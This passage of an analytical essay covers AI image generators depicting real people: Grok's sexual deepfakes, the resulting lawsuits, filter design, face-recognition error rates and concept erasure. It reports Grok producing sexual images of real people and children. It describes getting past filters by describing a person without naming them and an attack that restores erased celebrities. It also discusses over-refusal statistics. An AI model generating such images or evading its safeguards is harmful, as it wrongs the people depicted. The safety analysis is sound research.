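In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok's built-in image editor in a few words to alter a photograph of a real person. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, points out that a stranger could take an ordinary picture from someone's post, turn it into a sexual one and circulate it on the same site. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at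 least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number by extrapolating from a sample, so "at least" overstates its certainty.

These images clearly depicted real people by the tests of origin, intention and resemblance, because the user supplied a photograph of the person, meant to depict that person, and got a result that looked like them. The company's terms already prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, but the company failed to enforce them. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate.

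X at first blamed users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes its warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. In mid-January the company restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", which made the refusal depend partly on local law. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said those people did not consent. A later Reuters report, carried in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), describes that test and the first months of litigation. Grok's developer, formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI, is now called SpaceXSI and is part of SpaceX.

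Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and could fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case on 14 October. The European Commission is also investigating, and Vergnolle treats the outcome as still open in December.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, is suing in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Grok users made sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone chloroforms her before an assault. SpaceXSI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that the remaining images can't breach her privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as artificial and implausible. As reported, this defence depends on whether anyone would believe the images, not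 on whether they depict Asato. That would be a good answer to a complaint about deception, but if Benn and Mahr are right, a sexual fake can wrong someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

SpaceXSI also says it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details. If it did, the user's intention doesn't fully explain what the picture shows, and the company is hard to describe as a bystander. She wants a court order for permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Blocking her name would be simple, but it wouldn't stop a user who uploads her photograph without naming her. To stop that reliably, the company would probably have to store some record of her face.

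Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026 over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Stanciuc (2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both states allege that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about its safeguards. According to Popular AI, Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Neither state would have to show that a user broke any rule to prove these claims.

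Private suits are also under way. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has let a proposed class action by women shown in sexual deepfakes proceed there. In July, new plaintiffs joined a case against both SpaceXAI and Stability AI. According to Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, they say people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children. If the claim against Stability AI succeeds, a developer could be responsible for images it had no chance to refuse individually.

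In July, Grok's developer sued a man it accuses of using Grok to create sexual images of children, which fits its view that the user is to blame. It is also challenging a Minnesota law against explicit deepfakes. A federal judge refused to block that law on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

### When it doesn't matter who is in the picture

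A company that refuses all sexual images doesn't have to determine whether one shows a real person. OpenAI's 2025 generator was meant to refuse erotic pictures of anybody. Under that rule, the company would refuse a sexual version of any of the six cases without needing a list of names or a gallery of faces. The rule also protects the dentist in case C from appearing in pornography by accident, which no test of the user's intention could do. A company should likewise refuse all sexual images of children, whether the child is real or invented.

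A general ban on sexual images prevents adults from getting erotic pictures of imaginary people, which many would regard as harmless. Grok's developer chose not to impose such a ban and offered a "spicy" mode. Once a generator produces sexual images of invented adults, often the only difference between an allowed picture and a forbidden one is whether the person exists, and the company has to judge that correctly every time.

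A general ban doesn't entirely remove the question of whether an image depicts a real person, because the edges of the banned category are vague. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be an ordinary advertisement if she is invented or agreed to pose, but not if the program made it from a photograph of a real woman in a coat without her consent. Refusing all swimwear would avoid the problem, but few people would accept that rule.

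### Satire, news, memorials and users' own photographs

Other kinds of picture need to show a real person. A cartoon of a minister asleep at a summit stops being satire if the generator replaces the minister's face with a stranger's. DALL·E 3 did something similar when it changed Kim Jong-un to "a political leader". A block on all public figures therefore rules out most political cartoons. An opt-out lets the target of the satire forbid it, and OpenAI's description of its opt-out list includes no exception for people in power.

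Artists may also lose something. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art featuring public figures differently from photorealistic images. The request resembles Kirkpatrick's distinction between interpreting a person and simulating one, though here a program would make the painting. OpenAI's current wording already partly meets the request, because an image that looks like an oil painting is unlikely to confuse anyone about its authenticity.

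News images are harder to judge. Suppose a court bans cameras and a newspaper wants to show the defendant in the dock. A sketch is only worth printing if it depicts him, and readers know that someone drew it. A photorealistic image would identify him just as well, but readers could think he really had that expression. Both images depict the defendant, so a rule that distinguishes them has to consider the style and the label.

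With memorials, the person's identity is usually certain, but permission is a problem. If a woman uploads a photograph of her late father and asks the program to repair a tear across his face, or to place him beside her at her wedding, he can't give the explicit consent that OpenAI's 2025 guidance required. At least at launch, the ban on editing photographs of children would have applied to parents restoring a picture of a child who had died. A stranger could upload the same photographs to mock the families, and nothing in the files would distinguish the stranger from the daughter or the parents.

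A selfie shows whose face it is, but not whether that person is the one using the program. Sora's characters feature came close to solving this by having people record themselves. A statement of consent, by contrast, depends on the user's honesty. Group photographs are harder, because friends who agreed to pose may not have agreed to appear in whatever one of them makes from the picture.

### The case for permissive rules and the case for strict ones

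Jang argues that companies notice the harm an image might do but overlook what people lose when the system refuses. Broad restrictions feel safe to the people who write them, but they prevent jokes, lessons and uses that nobody at the company had thought of. A refusal can also insult the user. An earlier OpenAI model declined requests to make someone in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that those features were inherently offensive.

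The strict side can answer that the user enjoys the joke while the harm falls on the person shown, who often didn't choose to use the generator. A user who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the request or draw the picture, but a woman whose classmates have seen a sexual fake of her can't make them forget it. One company's refusal may also prevent some abuse even if a determined harasser will find another tool, because the events on X suggest that convenience matters a good deal. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years before one became available through Grok, right next to the pictures people post.

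A small calculation shows how much of this disagreement depends on the kind of image. Let $q$ be the probability that an image would wrong a real person, $H$ the harm if it does, and $B$ the benefit lost by refusing if it doesn't. Refusing is better when

$$qH > (1-q)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm would be 99 times as great as the benefit, as it might be for a realistic nude, the company should refuse once the chance of wronging someone exceeds 1 per cent. If the two are equal, as they might be for a mild cartoon, it should refuse only above 50 per cent. The same weak evidence that a face belongs to a real person could therefore justify refusing the nude and allowing the cartoon. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit, and people who think other people's enjoyment can't offset some wrongs will reject this calculation. But they still need a view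 on how sure a company must be, and it would be strange to demand the same certainty for the nude and the cartoon.

### How often the systems refuse

In OpenAI's own tests, the number of mistaken refusals that extra caution caused depended heavily on the kind of request. With prompts from human testers, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced forbidden output slightly but led to many more mistaken refusals. With prompts that another program wrote, the rate at which the system avoided forbidden output rose from 96.9 to 97.5 per cent, while the rate at which it avoided refusing legitimate requests fell from 89.9 to 83.0. But with prompts reflecting real-world use, the first rate rose from 92.9 to 93.2 per cent and the second fell only from 99.6 to 99.3. The first two sets were designed to probe the limits of the rules, where legitimate and forbidden requests look most alike. Satirists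 work near those limits, so they might constantly notice extra caution that ordinary users would rarely see.

The Sora 2 figures suggest that protecting real people need not mean refusing more. On sexual content that used someone's likeness, the output filters avoided unsafe results 98.4 per cent of the time and mistaken blocks 97.6 per cent of the time. Without a likeness, the figures were 96.0 and 96.2 per cent. This is only mild evidence, because the two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty, but it is consistent with a known likeness making a sexual video easier to judge.

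In April 2026 OpenAI compared checking the request with checking the finished image, using prompts designed to break all kinds of its rules, not just those on real people. In the standard mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the model produced 685 forbidden images from 3,112 attempts. The prompt check caught 529 of them and the image check caught 598. Together they caught 658, and the other 27 would have reached the user. The prompt check alone would have let through 156, and the image check alone 87.

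Slightly fewer forbidden images reached users with the successor model, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. In September OpenAI reported that 1.09 per cent of such prompts led to a forbidden image that the safeguards failed to stop, against 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0 in the same test. The successor's rate was 0.52 per cent for sexual content and 1.64 per cent for a mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people. Unlike the 2025 reports, neither of the 2026 reports gives a rate of mistaken refusals, so outsiders cannot tell from these reports how many cartoons and family photographs the newer safeguards wrongly refuse.

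## How classifiers try to detect a real person, and where they err

Before an image reaches the user, a company can search the prompt for names, check any uploaded photograph, compare the generated face with known faces, or ask another model who is in the picture. It can also retrain the generator so that it no longer produces a particular person's likeness. These methods miss different people because they use different evidence.

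### Names in the prompt

The simplest filter checks the prompt for names on a list. It roughly applies the intentional standard, because it treats the user's words as a sign of whom the user means. After its first trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI lengthened its list of public figures, had ChatGPT refuse some requests, and added a program that checked the finished images for public figures.

A list of names works for the named politician in case A. It won't include the neighbour in case B, but that hardly matters because the generator would draw a stranger anyway. It misses the other four cases, because the prompts in C, D and F name nobody and the user in E, who uploads a colleague's photograph, doesn't need to type a name.

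Users can also describe a person without naming them, as in "the first Black U.S. president", an example from *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had the same problem with gore, because a user could ask for "red liquid" instead of "blood". A language model that reads the whole request can catch many such descriptions, but it can't detect a person the request neither names nor describes.

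Filters that rely on names also raise false alarms. A man who shares a footballer's name may be unable to make his own birthday card. And a name in the text doesn't guarantee that the person is in the picture. Verma and colleagues found that the people and art styles they searched for in training data appeared in only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned them.

### Uploaded photographs

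A check on uploads looks for a real person in the photograph that the user supplies, on the assumption that an image shows the person in the photograph it was made from. The check applies only to case E, and it works without identifying the colleague because the edited image will probably show whoever is in the upload.

A classifier can rarely tell from the photograph alone whether an edit is acceptable. The same picture of the colleague could come with a request to put her on a beach or to undress her. OpenAI's 2026 system therefore analyses the upload and the prompt together. It could still mistake an invented person for a real one if a user saves a realistic picture of the dentist in case C and uploads it for editing, because nothing in the face shows that a program generated it.

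### Comparing faces

Face recognition can look for a person whom neither the prompt nor an upload reveals. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual steps. A program finds the face, aligns it, and turns it into an embedding. It then compares it with the embedding of a known person's photograph and produces a score.

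A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If each face were described by only two numbers, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ would score $24/25 = 0.96$, and $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ would score 0. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

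The program declares a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer genuine ones. Interpreting a score requires knowing how often pairs of strangers reach it. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent program scored them at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, but both results were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. A program from 2014 gave the same photographs a score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach.

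This method assumes the resemblance view. With a gallery of public figures, it can catch the politician in case A and the singer in case D, and it rightly lets through the stranger in case B. It misses the dentist, the colleague and the woman at the conference because they aren't in the gallery. It may also miss caricatures.

For case E, a company could compare the face in the edited image with the uploaded one to check whether the edit kept the likeness. False matches would be very rare because this takes only one comparison, whereas searching a gallery takes thousands or millions for each face.

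### How false matches add up

Let $f$ be the false match rate and $N$ the number of faces in the gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that someone who isn't in the gallery will match at least one face in it:

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N \approx Nf \quad \text{when } Nf \text{ is small.}$$

Here $1-f$ is the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match, and all $N$ comparisons must do so to avoid a false alarm. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats, 10,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, which works out to five false alarms a day.

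An image generator works on a much larger scale. Suppose it makes 10 million innocent images a day, each with one face, and the false match rate is again one in a million:

$$N = 10{,}000:\ P \approx 1\%, \qquad N = 1{,}000{,}000:\ P \approx 63\%.$$

With 10,000 faces in the gallery, the filter wrongly flags about 100,000 images a day. If another 1,000 images that day did show people in the gallery, and the filter caught them all, only about 1 per cent of the flagged images would be correct matches. With a million faces, the filter wrongly flags about 6.3 million images a day.

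The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match, but neither is quite true. A face that wrongly matches one person is more likely to match others who look similar. The average number of false matches per image is still $Nf$, but they are concentrated in fewer images, so the share of images flagged is lower than the formula predicts. NIST also warns that a significant minority of search programs don't simply make $N$ separate comparisons, and some of these keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows.

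Other features of generated images could make the true figure higher. A group scene has several faces, and each could be falsely matched. If generated faces tend to be more typical than real ones, they may also resemble more people than a random stranger's face does. Grother notes that very small faces and faces turned away from the camera produce more false matches, which is a problem for figures in the background.

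The usual remedy for a larger gallery is a higher threshold. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent with a million faces, the false match rate would have to fall to one in 100 million, and the program would then miss more of the people it was meant to find. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the program that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory searched a gallery of about 180,000 photographs 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who weren't.

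| Threshold | False matches per 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 326 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 131 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 81 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 found only another 2 per cent of the people in the gallery but multiplied the false alarms by more than 60. The test used fairly good photographs of real people. A generated face is often only an approximate likeness, so a filter with the same settings would probably miss more people than the table shows.

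### Errors that differ between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the British program wrongly matched 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. An image filter with the same error rates would flag about one in ten acceptable pictures of Black women and one in 2,500 of white people.

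The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match in a police search puts people in the gallery at risk, because they may become suspects. When an invented face is falsely matched to a real person, the mistake mainly affects the user, whose image the company refuses. Users who often ask for pictures of Black women would therefore get more unexplained refusals than other users.

At a threshold of 0.90, the program made no false matches in this test, but it still missed more people in some groups than in others. It found 97.9 per cent of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3 per cent of the white people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people. A company that chose this threshold would wrongly refuse fewer images but might protect Black public figures less well.

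NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen even with pristine images, mainly because faces are anatomically similar, so better photographs don't solve the problem. Differences between groups can arise when a program's training data contain too few faces from one group. Grother's observation that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces fits that explanation. In one NIST comparison, the testers set each program's threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women gave a false match. At that setting, one program falsely matched one in 16 East Asian women.

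The make-up of the gallery also affects the number of false matches. Grother describes a hypothetical gallery in which 20,000 people belong to a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 belong to a group with a rate of one in 10 million. If false matches happen only within each group, a thousand searches from each group give about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

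The British Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that it has bought a new program that can run at settings without significant differences between groups. A better program would help an image company too, but checking every match by eye would be difficult. If 100,000 images were flagged each day, checking them at 30 seconds each would take more than 800 hours of work a day. Reviewers also might not improve the results much, because Grother considers programs far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. People may do better with faces they know well, but a company's reviewers don't know the dentist's face as her patients do.

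### Whom a gallery can contain

A company can build a gallery of 10,000 public figures because their names and photographs are easy to find, which isn't true of private people. Even if it had a photograph of everyone alive, at a false match rate of one in a million each invented face would falsely match more than 8,000 people.

Private people could enrol by sending the company their photographs. If the dentist in case C enrolled, the filter could block pictures of her double even though no user had meant to depict her. But every enrolment slightly raises the chance that somebody else's innocent image will match. If a million people enrolled, the filter would flag most pictures of invented people unless the company raised the threshold.

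Enrolment also creates a privacy problem, because people would have to hand over biometric data to avoid appearing in images. A leak could be especially harmful because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and because a thief could use the data to generate the pictures they had enrolled to prevent. *PIU* (2026) describes one generator, Arc2Face, that produces pictures of a person from a face-recognition embedding. The stolen embeddings would have to be compatible with the generator.

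The company would also have to check that people were enrolling their own faces, since otherwise anyone could block pictures of someone else. Photographs go out of date, too. Grother reports that one program, searching ten years later, missed 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys first photographed in their early teens. And if only one of two identical twins enrolled, the filter might block pictures of both. In the British test, a pair of twins had similarity scores in the normal range for two photographs of one person.

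### Asking a model who is in the picture

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text, so a company can give it the prompt, any upload and the finished image, and ask whether a real person appears. OpenAI uses such a model to check inputs and outputs, and trains it to reason about the prompt's purpose. This kind of check can combine all three views of depiction because it uses evidence about resemblance, intention and origin.

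Clues such as a name badge or a familiar uniform can help a classifier identify someone in a cartoon whose face is only roughly drawn. But such clues can also mislead it. For example, a lectern and a flag might make it mistake an invented politician for a president.

The model can recognise the politician in case A and the singer in case D if it has learned their faces. In case E, it can detect that the user is editing someone's photograph without identifying the person. In cases C and F, it has neither a learned face nor a source photograph to use, so the women look like any other invented women. In case B, it has a private person's name and an unfamiliar face, so it can't determine whether the face is the neighbour's and may refuse a harmless picture of a stranger.

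It is unclear how often these models make such mistakes. OpenAI's September 2026 results don't show separately how often the safeguards recognised or missed a real person.

### Removing a person from the generator

Researchers can also retrain a finished generator so that a person's name no longer produces that person's face. They call this concept erasure or unlearning. In one common method, which Pham and colleagues set out, the new model learns to treat "Barack Obama" as the old model treated "a man". In the notation used earlier for diffusion, training reduces

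$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c_e) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,c_a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c_p) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,c_p) \rVert^2,$$

where $c_e$ is the name to erase, $c_a$ is the neutral substitute and $c_p$ is a prompt whose results should stay the same. A faster family of methods changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture.

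Removal fits the causal view best, because it is meant to break the link from a name to a face learned from photographs. It works on the politician in case A. It may miss the singer in case D, because her face can appear without her name, and the woman in case F, because nobody would think to remove her. In case C, the generator never learned the dentist's face from her photographs, so there is nothing to erase.

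Removing a name doesn't stop a user from uploading a photograph, as in case E. *IREU* (2026) addresses this by retraining the image encoder, the network that turns an uploaded photograph into numbers for the generator. Photographs of the protected person should no longer produce that person's face, while everyone else's should still work. *PIU* attempts something similar for Arc2Face and finds that the result depends heavily on which identity replaces the person's. The replacement must also be a face, and it could resemble another real person.

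### How studies decide that a person is gone

Many of these studies measure success with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a program that names the celebrity it thinks is in a picture. *Set You Straight* (2025) and *UnHype* (2026) use a list of 200 celebrities, removing 100 from a model and trying to keep the other 100. If the detector still names the removed people in a share $a$ of their pictures, and the others in a share $k$ of theirs, the usual combined score is

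$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-a} + \dfrac{1}{k}}.$$

If the detector identifies 10 per cent of the removed people and 80 per cent of the others, $H$ is about 0.85. A model that can no longer draw any recognisable face would score close to zero, because $k$ would be close to zero. *SELECT* (2025) chose a separate substitute for each celebrity instead of replacing them all with "a person". This raised the combined score from 82.0 to 88.0 per cent with one removal method but lowered it from 87.3 to 86.3 per cent with another.

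That study also checked whether the right name was among the detector's first three or five guesses. This is useful because a fan may still easily recognise someone whose name drops from first guess to second.

A low detection rate can also be misleading if the model has stopped drawing faces, because the detector counts a picture without a face as a failure to recognise the person. *TEA* (2026) points out this problem and therefore also reports the share of pictures that contain a face, which was at least 96.8 per cent for its own method.

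The choice of test pictures matters too. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests whether a method can remove one celebrity from a picture of two. It uses only prompts for which the detector recognised both people with at least 99 per cent confidence before the removal. This gives a clear starting point, but we learn little about people whom the model draws less well. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) checks for damage to other faces using four celebrities, whereas *TEA* uses 100.

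*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) uses a CLIP score instead of the detector. The score measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. The paper's method reduced the score for Bruce Lee to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for an earlier method. A lower score is weaker evidence than a face comparison, because a picture may fit a name less well when the clothes or setting change, even if the face stays the same.

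Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities from an image model, using either fixed wording or varied prompts, such as the person smiling or waving. They then had a vision-language model rate how much each picture resembled the real celebrity, from 0 to 4, and converted the ratings to percentages. With the removal method ACE, switching from fixed wording to varied prompts lowered the removed celebrities' score from 29.5 to 13.5 per cent and hardly affected other celebrities. With another method, UCE, the switch lowered the removed celebrities' score from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent, but it also lowered the score for other celebrities from 31.4 to 24.4 per cent.

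A model may still be able to depict a person who seems to have been erased from it. Pham and colleagues also attacked two of their models by adding noise meant to bring the erased celebrities back. The attack raised resemblance from 13.6 to 39.6 per cent in the model trained with fixed wording, and from 6.1 to 14.9 per cent in the one trained with varied prompts. This matters most for open models, which people can run on their own computers.

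All of these scores concern famous people, whose faces the detector or vision-language model can probably recognize. To show that a private person's likeness had been removed, researchers would need photographs of that person and, ideally, judgments from people who know them.
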